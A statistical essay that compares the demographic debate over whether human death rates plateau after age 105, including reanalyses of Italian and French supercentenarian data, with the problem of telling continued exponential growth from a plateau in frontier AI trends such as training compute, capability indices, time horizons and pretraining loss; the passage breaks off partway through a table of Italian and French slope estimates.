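# Telling continued exponential growth from a plateau with few data points: the mortality of the oldest people and the trends of frontier AI

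## The two questions and the quantities behind them

Human death rates rise exponentially through adult life, doubling about every eight years. Demographers disagree on whether the rise continues after about age 105 or levels off. Researchers who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem. Several measures of the most capable AI systems have grown exponentially for years, and forecasters want to know whether that growth will continue, speed up or flatten. Both fields have plenty of data on the early part of the curve, but the answer depends on the most extreme or most recent observations, which are few. Curves that fit the early data equally well can diverge where the data are scarce.

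### Hazard, the Gompertz law and the plateau

The hazard, which demographers also call the force of mortality, is the instantaneous death rate at a given age among people still alive at that age. If S(x) is the share of people who survive to age x, and f(x) is the density of deaths at that age, then the hazard is h(x) = f(x)/S(x). Because it is a rate per year and not a probability, it can exceed 1. Dividing today's hazard by 365 gives the probability of dying tomorrow (Rootzén and Zholud, 2017, *Human life is unlimited*).

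The British actuary Benjamin Gompertz found the exponential pattern in 1825, in the life tables that insurers used to price annuities. His law is now written h(x) = a·exp(bx), where h(x) is the hazard at age x, a sets the overall level of mortality and b sets how fast it rises with age. The logarithm of the hazard therefore rises in a straight line. The doubling time is ln 2/b, so a doubling every eight years means that b is about 0.087, or a rise of about 9% with each year of age. *Deciphering death* (Kirkwood, 2015) reports that the slope is similar across very different populations. After age 40, the doubling time was close to eight years in India in 1900, Mexico in 1940 and Sweden in 1949. Australian prisoners in Japanese camps in 1945 died at far higher rates than civilians at home, but the two lines were parallel on a logarithmic scale, which means that a was higher in the camps and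 b was the same.

A plateau is a range of ages over which the hazard stops rising and stays constant. Deceleration means that the hazard still rises, but more slowly than the Gompertz law implies. Gavrilov and Gavrilova (2019), in *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*, describe the usual account, in which deceleration begins around age 80. Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021), in *Is there a cap on longevity?*, a review of the statistical evidence, regard it as beyond doubt that the hazard keeps rising to at least 105. Popular writing tends to confuse deceleration with a plateau. Schley, in *Do Our Odds of Dying Ever Stop Increasing With Age?*, puts the plateau too early by telling readers that the odds of dying are about the same at 110 as at 95. The dispute is about what happens after 105. Belzile and colleagues find a plateau, perhaps from about 109, and a common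 explanation is that the frailest people die first and leave a hardier group behind. Gavrilov and Gavrilova think that wrongly recorded ages have produced much of the apparent levelling.

Gompertz himself thought he saw a plateau. In his tables, the yearly death rate was almost constant at 0.25 from age 92, and he reasoned that this would make it appear "that there was no positive limit to a person's age". Much larger modern records show that the hazard keeps rising well past 92, so his plateau, the earliest in the literature, was probably false.

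His reasoning about limits was still sound. Under a constant hazard h, the chance of surviving one more year is exp(−h) at any age. With h = 0.7 that chance is 0.497, so about half of the survivors die each year. Rootzén and Zholud estimated a mean remaining life of 1.34 years after age 110, which corresponds to a hazard of about 0.75 and a 47% chance of surviving each year. They compare this to a yearly coin toss. (Their abstract mistakenly gives 47% as the chance of dying.) Under a plateau, the chance of reaching each further year of age roughly halves but never becomes zero, so no age is impossible. Great ages would still be very rare. At a hazard of 0.7, about one in 1.2 million people who reach 110 would reach 130.

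Human lifespan could have no maximum even if the hazard never levels off. Under the Gompertz law, the hazard grows without end but is finite at every age, so a tiny chance of survival always remains. A maximum lifespan requires the hazard to go to infinity at some finite age, which demographers sometimes call a "wall of death". Whether the hazard levels off is therefore a separate question from whether human life has a cap, and neither of the two curves compared here, the exponential and the plateau, has a cap.

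A plateau and continued exponential growth predict different numbers of survivors at the highest ages. Suppose 1,000 people are alive at 110, when the hazard is 0.7. If the hazard stays there, about 497 of them will be alive a year later. If it keeps doubling every eight years, about 481 will be. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of 16. By age 118, the expected number of survivors is 3.7 on the plateau and 0.3 under the Gompertz law, a twelvefold difference, but one that involves only a handful of people. A study's statistical power to detect such a difference depends on how many people it follows and for how long.

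### Truncation and censoring

Truncation and censoring of the records can bend the curve even when every recorded age is correct. Truncation occurs when a sampling rule keeps some cases out of the data altogether. Someone who studies fish with a coarse net, for example, never sees the small ones and can't tell from the catch how many there were. Censoring loses less information. A timekeeper who leaves the finish line of a marathon after five hours knows that the remaining runners exist and that each took more than five hours, but not how much more.

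Studies of the very old usually collect deaths between two calendar dates, which truncates the data at both ends. Belzile and colleagues give the example of French records that stop at the end of 2017, where a person born in 1910 can appear only if they died before the age of 108. The highest recorded age at death therefore falls among later birth years, which looks like shrinking lifespans but is caused only by the closing date.

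Statisticians can correct this distortion because they know the dates. For each person, they work out the earliest and latest ages at which a death would have entered the data. They then replace the plain probability of dying at the recorded age with the probability given that the death fell between those limits. For a censored case, such as a woman still alive when the study ends, they use the probability of surviving at least that long.

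None of this helps when the rule for including cases is unknown. The Gerontology Research Group's list of validated supercentenarians (people aged 110 or over) has no specified sampling scheme, and record-holders may well be more likely to be included than people who died at 110. For that reason, Belzile and colleagues consider the list unsuitable for statistical analysis.

### What AI researchers measure

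No single number plays the part of the hazard in AI. Forecasters use several, and they behave differently when progress slows.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It measures what goes into a model and doesn't directly measure what the model can do. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research group's public database of models, gives a common rule of thumb for language models: six times the number of parameters (the adjustable weights inside the model), times the number of training examples, times the number of passes through them. When a developer withholds those figures, Epoch AI works from the chips used and the length of the training run, or infers compute from the model's test results. The 90% range around an estimate is a factor of 3 in either direction for the best-documented models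 and about 31 for the worst-documented.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually scored by the share that a model gets right. This score cannot grow exponentially for long because it cannot exceed 100%. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close together to separate statistically and are also near the benchmark's ceiling. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the error expected from a test of that size, and found saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks. A score at the ceiling gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, which may be much higher. Scores can also bunch together well below the ceiling, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation, though they acknowledge that the two are often hard to distinguish in practice. Flat benchmark scores may therefore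 mean that the test has become too easy or that models have stopped improving on it.

One way round saturation is to join many benchmarks into a single scale. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tasks together, from one set of results, even when different people sat different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies it to AI models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach, and the index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The current formula, in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

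expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope governs how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. On ARC-AGI, a benchmark with a steep slope, a rise from 140 to 150 on the index lifts the expected score from 25% to 72%. On WeirdML, which has the same difficulty and a shallower slope, the same rise lifts it from 39% to 59%.

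The ECI has no natural zero, so it makes no sense to speak of it doubling. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Each added point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a constant factor. In this respect the index is already logarithmic, so steady progress appears as a straight line without a log transform.

The time horizon is measured in human working time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives agents (AI models set up to carry out tasks on their own) more than a hundred software tasks and measures how long human experts take to do the same work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent should succeed half the time. METR fits a curve of success against human completion time and reads off where it crosses 50%. The number refers to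 the amount of human labour the model can replace, as one of the measure's main authors explained in a METR note (2026) correcting the common reading that it is how long a model can work unattended. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a task that takes a human two hours in minutes.

The last measure, pretraining loss, comes from the first stage of training, in which a base model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over many tokens, and lower is better. A probability of one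 half gives a loss of 0.69, and one quarter gives 1.39. The arithmetic is the same as for the hazard, where a constant rate of about 0.7 a year meant even odds of surviving the year.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed the loss as a common yardstick for AI developers and published a series of measurements from OpenAI, where he is chief scientist. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss misses everything a model gains in later stages of training, and that losses are hard to compare across developers, who split text into tokens differently and train on different data.

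### Matching the two fields

This report compares the hazard of death, plotted against age, with an AI measure plotted against calendar date. Extreme old age corresponds to the latest AI releases. A straight line on the demographers' logarithmic plot corresponds to a straight line through the AI data, once each measure is on a suitable scale.

| Quantity | Plotted against | If the trend continues | If it reaches a plateau |
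|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Age | Straight rising line on a log scale | Constant death rate among survivors |
| Training compute | Release date | Straight rising line on a log scale | New frontier models use no more compute than the last ones |
| Benchmark score | Release date | Rises until it nears 100% | Top scores bunch together, at the ceiling or below it |
| ECI | Release date | Straight rising line on an ordinary scale | Index stops rising |
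| Time horizon | Release date | Straight rising line on a log scale | Horizon stops lengthening |
| Pretraining loss | Release date | Loss keeps falling | Loss stops falling |

However, the data are sparse for different reasons, which limits the analogy. Mortality data thin out because death, the thing under study, removes the people who would have supplied the next observation. Rootzén and Zholud put a woman's chance of reaching 110 at about 2 in 100,000, and a man's at a tenth of that. Their main dataset held 566 supercentenarians, of whom ten lived past 115. Demographers at least know why their sample shrinks and roughly how fast, and they can wait for more people to reach 110.

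Frontier models (those among the most capable at their release) are few because developers build few of them, not because capable models drop out of the data. Even fewer are recorded, because developers choose what to disclose. When Veo 2 was a recent video model, Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and it estimated the compute from other evidence for those without reported details. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes an OpenAI loss series that covers 13 models. Developers' decisions about what to build and disclose follow no published sampling rule, so the AI records are more like the Gerontology Research Group's list than a register of deaths between two known dates.

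Even the better-documented measures have few data points. Epoch AI's table of models that set a new ECI record lists six entries from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. Two adjacent entries, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex, differ by about one ECI point, and each has an uncertainty interval more than four points wide.

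## How much data it takes to tell the curves apart

The closer two curves lie over the ages or dates in the data, the larger the sample a researcher needs to tell them apart. In mortality research, the main alternative to the Gompertz law bends away from it so gradually that twenty thousand deaths may not be enough to detect the bend. This alternative is also the S-curve that forecasters fit to the growth of technologies, with time in place of age.

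### Frailty and the gamma-Gompertz curve

Suppose that everyone follows the Gompertz law but some people are frailer than others. A person with frailty z has the hazard z·a·exp(bx), where x is the number of years since the model's starting age, so doubling frailty doubles the risk at every age. Because the frail tend to die first, the average frailty of the survivors falls with age, and the population's hazard rises by a smaller percentage each year than any individual's. The actuary R. E. Beard offered this explanation in 1959. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard built it into life tables in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality* (1979) and concluded that standard life tables underestimate how fast individuals age.

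A formula requires some assumption about how frailty varies. Vaupel and Missov (2014), in *Unobserved population heterogeneity*, set out the usual derivation, in which frailty at the starting age follows a gamma distribution (a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers) with mean 1 and variance s. Let H(x) = (a/b)(exp(bx) − 1) be the Gompertz hazard added up from the starting age to age x. A person with frailty z survives to x with probability exp(−zH(x)). Weighting the starting distribution by these survival chances gives another gamma distribution, whose mean is 1/(1 + sH(x)). That is the average frailty of the survivors, and multiplying it by the Gompertz hazard gives the hazard of the population:

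h(x) = a·exp(bx) / (1 + s(a/b)(exp(bx) − 1)).

If s is zero, the denominator is 1 and the hazard follows the Gompertz law. If s is positive, the exponential terms eventually dominate the numerator and denominator, and the hazard levels off at b/s. With b = 0.087, a plateau at 0.7 corresponds to an s of about 0.124.

Under this model, a population's death rate can plateau even though each person's risk keeps rising. But a plateau does not prove the model right. Vaupel and Missov point out that a population of identical people with a constant hazard would also produce one, as would infinitely many other combinations.

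The population's hazard grows at the rate b − s·h(x), which starts near b and shrinks to zero as the hazard approaches b/s. A quantity whose growth rate falls linearly as it grows follows a logistic curve, so the gamma-Gompertz hazard is an S-curve.

Estimates of s from real data are small. *Information measures and design issues in the study of mortality deceleration* (Böhnstedt, Gampe and Putter, 2021) fitted the model to 20,917 Catholic French-Canadian women who were born in Quebec between 1880 and 1896 and died there at 90 or older. Parish registers confirmed their ages. With the model starting at age 60, the estimates were a = 0.015, b = 0.085 and s = 0.043. These values imply a plateau at a hazard of about 2, where 86% of survivors would die within a year, and the hazard reaches half that level only at 117. At 110 the hazard is 0.69 and still rising at a rate that would double it every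 12.5 years. A positive s is therefore evidence of deceleration, but not necessarily of a plateau at any age that people reach.

A pure Gompertz curve can closely match this one. *Shifting attention to old age* (Böhnstedt, Putter and colleagues, 2019) used one in its simulations, with values modelled on the same women and a lower slope of 0.0726.

| Age | Hazard, gamma-Gompertz | Hazard, Gompertz with a lower slope |
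|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.361 |
| 110 | 0.690 | 0.747 |

The lower slope absorbs nearly all of the bend up to age 100. Three quarters of the women had died by 96.

### A test at the edge of the range

The standard test for deceleration is a likelihood-ratio test of s = 0. The researcher fits both models and takes twice the difference between their log-likelihoods (the logarithms of the probabilities they assign to the observed deaths). In ordinary problems with one extra parameter, a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

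The usual 5% threshold of 3.84 is too high here, because s is a variance and cannot be negative. If the Gompertz law is true, chance will bend the data slightly upwards about half the time. The model would then fit best with a negative s, but it doesn't allow one, so the estimate and the test statistic are both zero. Because the statistic is zero about half the time, the correct 5% threshold is 2.71. A researcher who uses 3.84 is testing at the 2.5% level and will miss some real departures from the Gompertz law. Patricio (2026), in *Boundary inference for the Makeham term in mortality models*, works through the same problem for another quantity that cannot be negative, the constant background risk that some models add at every age.

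Using the right threshold helps only a little. Böhnstedt (2021), in *Statistical methods for frailty models*, a thesis that reprints a 2019 article written with Jutta Gampe, gives an approximate formula for the power of the corrected test:

power ≈ 1 − Φ(1.645 − √n·s/κ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, n is the number of people, and κ measures how poorly a single lifespan pins down s when a and b have to be estimated from the same data. Because changes in a and b can mimic a change in s, κ is large. And because n enters through its square root, four times as many people count only twice as much.

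The test gave a p-value of 0.121 for the French-Canadian women and 0.283 for 10,878 men from the same cohorts, so neither result was significant. Böhnstedt, Gampe and Putter put the power of the test at 28.7% for the women and 14.2% for the men. These figures add little, because they were calculated as if the estimated s were the true value, and a non-significant estimate always gives a power below about one half. The paper's calculations for other samples are more useful. If s really is 0.043, a sample of about 105,000 women aged 90 and over would give a power of 78%. Adding the deaths between ages 80 and 89 to the existing sample would give a power of 90% with only about 70,000 women.

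Deaths in people's eighties help so much, even though the two curves barely differ there, because they fix the Gompertz slope. The model then can't fit the bend at later ages by lowering the slope. Survivors to 90 are also more alike in frailty than survivors to 80, so there is less selection left to observe among them. But the gain depends on the Gompertz law holding exactly from 80 onwards, since any other irregularity at those ages would show up in the model as frailty.

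### Counting deaths among the oldest

Researchers who study only people over 105 or 110 often ask the simpler question of whether the hazard rises at all at those ages. They write the hazard as λ·exp(βx), where x is the number of years above the starting age, and test whether the slope β is zero. When the hazard is nearly constant at λ, remaining lifespans follow an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 1/λ, or about 1.4 years for λ = 0.7 per year. The standard error of the slope is 1 divided by the product of this standard deviation and the square root of the number of deaths, D, which gives about λ/√D.

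With λ = 0.7 and 1,000 deaths, the standard error is 0.022. A true slope of 0.1, slightly steeper than the usual Gompertz slope, would be 4.5 standard errors from zero and would very likely be detected. A slope of 0.03 would be only 1.4 standard errors from zero, short of the 1.645 that a one-sided test requires. With 100 deaths, the standard error is 0.07, and even a slope of 0.1 would usually go undetected.

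| Deaths | Standard error of the slope | Slope detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.070 | 0.174 |
| 400 | 0.035 | 0.087 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.055 |
| 3,789 | 0.011 | 0.028 |

About 400 deaths are thus enough to distinguish a flat hazard from one that keeps doubling every eight years. The French-Canadian study had fifty times as many deaths but low power, because it tested for a much smaller departure from exponential growth. A plateau at 110 means the slope has dropped from 0.087 to zero, whereas the women's data bent only slightly over the ages at which most of them died.

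The largest sample in the table comes from *The question of the human mortality plateau*, in which Dang, Camarda and colleagues followed 3,789 French people from age 105 until death. The study found a slope that differed from zero, contrary to earlier estimates from Italy. A sample of that size can detect a slope about a third as steep as the Gompertz law implies.

A slope that isn't significantly different from zero is weak evidence for a plateau unless the sample is large. With 1,000 deaths, such a slope is compatible with both a flat hazard and one that doubles every 23 years. The formula also assumes that researchers observe every death above the starting age. A study window that cuts off the earliest and latest deaths narrows the spread of ages and raises the standard error above the value the formula gives. The formula assumes correct ages as well, but errors in the records can shift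 the slope, and collecting more deaths with the same errors won't correct this.

### The same problem in a growth curve

A logistic growth curve has the form y = K/(1 + exp(−r(t − m))), where K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and m is the date at which y reaches half the ceiling. Long before m, the curve is almost identical to the exponential K·exp(r(t − m)). It then falls below that exponential by a factor of 1 + exp(r(t − m)), which is still only 2 at m, when y is already halfway to its ceiling.

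| Distance from the midpoint, in early doubling times | Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 before | 11% | 0.17 |
| 2 before | 20% | 0.32 |
| 1 before | 33% | 0.58 |
| At the midpoint | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 after | 67% | 1.58 |

For the French-Canadian women, the midpoint was at age 117, and three doubling times earlier was about age 93. Most of their deaths therefore came from the part of the curve that fell short of exponential growth by a tenth to a quarter of a doubling.

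The shortfalls in the table assume that the early exponential is known exactly. In practice the forecaster has to estimate it from the same few points, and, as with the Gompertz slope, a slightly different straight line will absorb part of the bend. A simple way to allow for this is to plot the data on a logarithmic scale, fit a straight line plus a quadratic term, and ask whether the quadratic term differs from zero. For n evenly spaced points over T years, each with an independent scatter of σ doublings, the standard error of that term is about 13.4σ/(T²√n). (The 13.4 is the square root of 180, which comes from the variance of t² over an evenly covered interval.)

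With 14 AI models released over three years, on a measure that doubles about three times a year with a scatter of half a doubling, the standard error of the quadratic term is 0.2. If growth had sped up from 1.8 doublings a year at the start to 4.2 at the end, the quadratic term would be 0.4, only two standard errors from zero. If growth had slowed from 4.2 to 1.8, the term would be −0.4, which is equally far from zero. Both cases produce nine doublings in total, the same as steady growth, and neither differs from the best straight line by more than 0.6 of a doubling. Yet if each trend continued for one more year, the measure would grow 24-fold in the accelerating case, 8-fold in the steady case and less than 3-fold in the slowing case.

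Extra time helps far more than extra models, because the formula squares T. Twice as many models over the same three years would cut the standard error by 29%, while another three years of releases at the same pace would cut it by more than 80%. Extending the series is like adding the deaths between ages 80 and 89, and it relies on the same assumption, that one law held throughout. The formula also treats each model's scatter as independent. If several models come from one developer, or if a flaw in the test affects all the recent ones together, 14 points carry less information than 14 independent points would.

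### Locating a ceiling early

Forecasters who fit S-curves usually take the S shape for granted and try to estimate the ceiling. Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured how well this works by fitting some 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. (Modis later quoted the confidence level as 95%.)

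Both conditions are hard to meet. An error of 10% is about 0.14 of a doubling, far less than the half doubling of scatter in the AI example, and even the best-documented estimates of training compute are uncertain by a factor of 3. Covering half of the curve is harder still, since nobody can tell whether growth is past its midpoint without already knowing the ceiling. Before the midpoint, the data hardly constrain the ceiling. By the arithmetic above, a curve with a ceiling nine times as high as the latest value differs from a curve with no ceiling by 0.17 of a doubling at the last data point. Debecker and Modis also drew all their simulated data from logistic curves, so their error margins can't be used to decide whether growth is logistic.

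In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), Modis looks back on more than 15,000 of his own fits to historical data. He reports that fitting programs generally put the ceiling too low, and that noise makes this worse. To compensate, he runs several fits that weight the data differently, often with the most recent points counting most, and keeps the highest ceiling "within reason". Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years. In 2004, Golden and Zantek criticised the forecast as inaccurate. Modis replied that he had been unlucky and that 18% was within the expected error. That may be true, but with such a wide error margin, the forecast would have been poor evidence about the S-curve whether it failed or succeeded.

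The choice of series also matters. Modis fitted one S-curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to its cumulative revenue, and got very different forecasts. He chose between them based on whether he thought the company was a passing phenomenon, which the revenue figures could not show.

### Good fit, selection scores and forecasts

Goodness of fit measures how close a curve comes to the data used to fit it. The gamma-Gompertz model can never fit worse than the Gompertz law, because it includes the Gompertz law as a special case, so a better fit alone is no reason to prefer it. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) corrects for this by adding a two-point penalty for each parameter. But Böhnstedt shows that when the true value of s is zero, the correct penalty for including it is about one point, again because the estimate is zero half the time.

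Different criteria can also select different models for the same data. For the French-Canadian women, the corrected AIC favored the Gompertz law by 0.3 points, which is close to a tie. Böhnstedt, Putter and colleagues also devised a focused criterion, which selects the model likely to give the smaller error for one chosen quantity, such as the bend in the curve at age 100. It selected the gamma-Gompertz model for the women and the Gompertz law for the men. In simulations with 10,000 survivors to age 90, the focused criterion detected real deceleration 83% more often than the corrected AIC did, but in simulations of a pure Gompertz law with about 20,000 survivors, it falsely indicated deceleration in about a quarter of the samples. In large samples it behaves like a likelihood-ratio test at the 26% level, and the p-value was below that level for the women (0.121) but not for the men (0.283).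 The two criteria disagreed about the women because they allow different rates of false alarm.

Patricio and Missov (2023), in *Using a Penalized Likelihood to Detect Mortality Deceleration*, warn that minor changes in the data can reverse the choice of model. Their alternative subtracts a penalty that pulls small estimates of s to exactly zero. In their simulations it was wrong less than 0.2% of the time in either direction. But the positive values of s they simulated were 0.2 and 0.8, roughly five and nineteen times the French-Canadian estimate, so they haven't shown that the method works when s is positive but small.

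None of these scores measures how well a curve forecasts beyond the range of the data. The AIC estimates how well a fitted model would predict new data from the same source, which for the French-Canadian women means more deaths at about the same ages. The two curves that nearly coincided at age 100 give hazards of 1.10 and 1.54 at age 120.

A held-out test comes closer to measuring how well a curve forecasts. The researcher fits the curve to the earlier data only and checks it against the later data. Kiss, Németh and Vető (2024), in *Modelling the age distribution of longevity leaders*, did this with a gamma-Gompertz model of the age of the world's oldest living person. The model fit the whole record from 1955 to 2019 well. When they refitted it to the years up to 1988 alone, the actual age was outside the model's band most of the time after 2000. The band extended only one standard deviation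 on each side, so some misses were to be expected, and one long-lived record-holder can keep the actual age far from the model's prediction for years. Still, the good fit to the full record gave no sign that a forecast from the earlier data would miss so often.

When data are scarce, holding some out for a test makes the estimate of curvature much less precise. If a forecaster with 14 models over three years sets aside the final year, about nine models over two years remain, and the standard error of the quadratic term rises from 0.2 to 0.56. For the quadratic term to be two standard errors from zero, the growth rate would have to rise or fall by about 4.5 doublings a year between the start and end of those two years.

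## Italians aged 105 and over

The best-known evidence for a plateau comes from Italy. In *The plateau of human mortality*, Barbi, Lagona and colleagues (2018) followed the country's residents aged 105 and over for seven years and found no rise in the death rate with age. Other statisticians have since reanalysed the Italian records. Demographers in Paris applied the same method to French records and did find a rise, although the estimates from the two countries differ less than the conclusions suggest.

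### The records

Italy's national statistics institute, ISTAT, identified people aged 105 and over from the lists of residents that municipalities draw up every 1 January. It required their municipalities to provide a death certificate for everyone who had died and a certificate of survival for everyone expected to be still alive. For people who reached 110, it also collected the birth certificate. The data run from 1 January 2009 to 31 December 2015 and cover 3,836 people born between 1896 and 1910, 463 of them men.

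Most of the Italians in the study turned 105 during its seven years. The other 472 were already past 105 when it began. Each of them is counted only from their age on that day, because people born in the same years who had died earlier are not in the data. By the end of the study, 2,883 people had died and 953 were still alive, so the survivors' lifespans are censored. Censoring affects the youngest cohort most. Of the 659 people born in 1910, only 172 died before the study ended.

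The likelihood accounts for both kinds of incomplete record. Let e be a person's age on entering observation and x their age at death or at the end of the study, both in years past 105. A death contributes f(x)/S(e), the density of deaths at x among people who survived to e. Someone still alive contributes S(x)/S(e). If the hazard is a constant h, these contributions are h·exp(−h(x − e)) and exp(−h(x − e)), and their product over everyone is h^D·exp(−hT), where D is the number of deaths and T is the total time lived under observation. This is largest when h = D/T, so the estimated hazard under the plateau model is deaths divided by person-years. The Italian file has 2,883 deaths in about 4,600 person-years, which gives a hazard of 0.622.

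Ignoring the truncation and censoring would substantially change the estimate of mean remaining life. Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2020), in the preprint of *Human mortality at extreme age*, estimated 1.25 years for Italians over 107 when they ignored both, and 1.45 years with the correct likelihood. The 95% intervals do not overlap.

### A slope close to zero

Barbi and colleagues then let the hazard vary with age, year of birth and sex:

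h(x) = a·exp(bx)·exp(β₁C + β₂M),

where x is years past 105, C is the year of birth minus 1904, and M is 1 for men and 0 for women. A plateau means b = 0. With b fixed at zero, the estimated hazard for women born in 1904 is 0.645, with a 95% interval of about 0.61 to 0.68. That corresponds to a 47.5% chance of dying within a year and a mean remaining life of 1.55 years. With b left free, the estimate is 0.013 with a standard error of 0.017, so the interval runs from −0.020 to 0.046.

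The likelihood-ratio test of b = 0 gave a p-value of 0.44. Belzile and colleagues object that the p-value should be 0.22, because a Gompertz slope cannot be negative. They are right if the only alternative to a plateau is a rising hazard, but Barbi and colleagues explicitly allowed a falling one too, so 0.44 is correct for their test. Neither value is close to statistical significance.

The interval does rule out a rise as steep as the one at younger ages. Between ages 65 and 80, the hazard of Italian women born in 1904 grew with a slope of 0.103, more than twice the upper limit for ages past 105. Extending that early line to 105 gives a hazard of 0.92, far above the estimated 0.645. This gap developed between 80 and 105, so it shows that the rise slowed before 105 but not what happened afterwards.

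A gentle rise is much harder to rule out. In the study's simulations, with a starting hazard of 0.65, the test detected a slope of 0.08 in 99% of samples, 0.06 in 93%, 0.04 in 60% and 0.02 in 21%. Barbi and colleagues reply that a slope below 0.04 could hardly matter to people with less than two years to live. That is a fair point about someone aged 105, but it is weaker as a point about the shape of the curve, because a slope of 0.04 sustained for 15 years would raise the hazard by 82%.

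The data also cover a short range of ages. Of the 3,836 people, 1,874 were under observation at 106, 415 at 108 and 88 at 110, and 90% of the person-years came before 108. The Italian plateau is in effect an estimate for three years of life. Over three years, the usual Gompertz slope of 0.087 would raise the hazard by 30%, and a slope of 0.013 would raise it by 4%. Barbi and colleagues concede that the trend might change at some later age, but rely on separate studies of people over 110 to argue that it doesn't. At their most careful, they write that death rates "reach or closely approach a plateau after age 105". In their one-line summary, they make the stronger claim that mortality above 105 is apparently constant.

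### Older, or born earlier?

The result depends on including a term for year of birth. In the preferred model, the hazard falls by about 2% with each later birth year. When Barbi and colleagues left that term out, the slope rose to 0.029 with a standard error of 0.014, and the test rejected a constant hazard (p = 0.04, or 0.02 in a one-sided test for a rising hazard).

| Model fitted to the Italian data | Slope b (standard error) | Change in hazard per birth year | AIC |
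|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 0 (fixed) | none | 8,510.3 |
| Gompertz | 0.029 (0.014) | none | 8,508.2 |
| Constant hazard, cohort trend | 0 (fixed) | −2.0% | 8,505.6 |
| Gompertz, cohort trend | 0.013 (0.017) | −1.6% | 8,507.1 |

The seven-year window ties age to year of birth. Almost everyone observed at 110 was born before 1906, while people born in 1910 were observed only at 105. If the oldest people in the data die at a higher rate, that could be because they are older or because they were born earlier. A model in which mortality is flat with age but changes with year of birth has the same number of parameters as one in which it rises with age and doesn't depend on year of birth. At their best fits, the data are about 3.6 times as probable under the first model as under the second. This mild preference is most of the statistical case for a plateau starting at 105.

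Barbi and colleagues offer two checks. They plot the cumulative hazard of women born in 1904, so that differences between birth years cannot affect the result, and see a straight line, as a constant hazard implies. But only 302 of these women died during the study. By the formula for power given earlier, the standard error of the slope is about 0.037, which is too large to detect a true slope of 0.029. They also estimate a separate hazard for each birth year and find that it declines from the 1898 cohort to the 1910 cohort. However, each estimate averages over all the ages observed, and the earlier cohorts were observed at higher ages, so a hazard that rises with age would produce the same pattern.

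People of different ages in the same calendar year were born in different years, so comparing them mixes the effect of age with the effect of birth year. More data from the same window would not remove this problem. In the model with both terms, following one cohort as it ages gives a slope of 0.013, but comparing people of different ages in a single calendar year gives 0.013 + 0.016 = 0.029. The claim of an Italian plateau therefore applies to cohorts as they age. Barbi and colleagues chose to follow cohorts because they wanted to know how risk changes over a person's life.

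Gavrilov and Gavrilova consider Italy a poor basis for a general law because mortality past 105 has been falling there over time, which they describe as unusual. When a cohort lives through such a decline, mortality at each higher age has fallen by the time the cohort reaches it, so its death rates rise less steeply with age. Gavrilov and Gavrilova cite Feehan, who found that the Gompertz law fitted old-age mortality poorly in France and Italy but reasonably well in Sweden and the Netherlands, and suspected that historical improvements had caused the difference. On this view, the flat curve may describe these Italians correctly without being a property of ageing.

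### Raising the starting age

In the published version of *Human mortality at extreme age*, Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021) asked at what age the hazard becomes flat. They dropped the cohort term and refitted the Italian data from successively higher starting ages, using the generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values. Its hazard is 1/(σ + γx), where x is now the number of years past the starting age. The hazard is constant at 1/σ if γ is zero. If γ is negative, it rises ever faster and becomes infinite at a finite age, which caps lifespan.

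The estimate of γ was −0.05 (p = 0.04) from age 105 and −0.07 (p = 0.01) from 106, so a constant hazard fits the Italian data poorly from either age. From 107 the estimate was −0.02 (p = 0.70), and from 108 upwards a constant hazard fitted well. Belzile and colleagues chose 108 and estimated a hazard of 0.69, with an interval of 0.62 to 0.77. Theirs is the reanalysis that most supports Barbi and colleagues, but it starts the plateau three years later and excludes nine tenths of the original sample.

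The preprint repeats the analysis with a Gompertz baseline, for Italy and for a larger French dataset. The yearly slope b used here is the baseline's shape parameter divided by its scale parameter, so the slopes and standard errors below are approximate.

| Starting age | Italians | Slope (standard error) | p-value | French | Slope (standard error) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 3,836 | 0.03 (0.01) | 0.02 | 9,835 | 0.05 (0.01) | below 0.01 |
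| 106 | 1,874 | 0.05 (0.02) | 0.01 | 5,034 | 0.03 (0.01) | below 0.01 |
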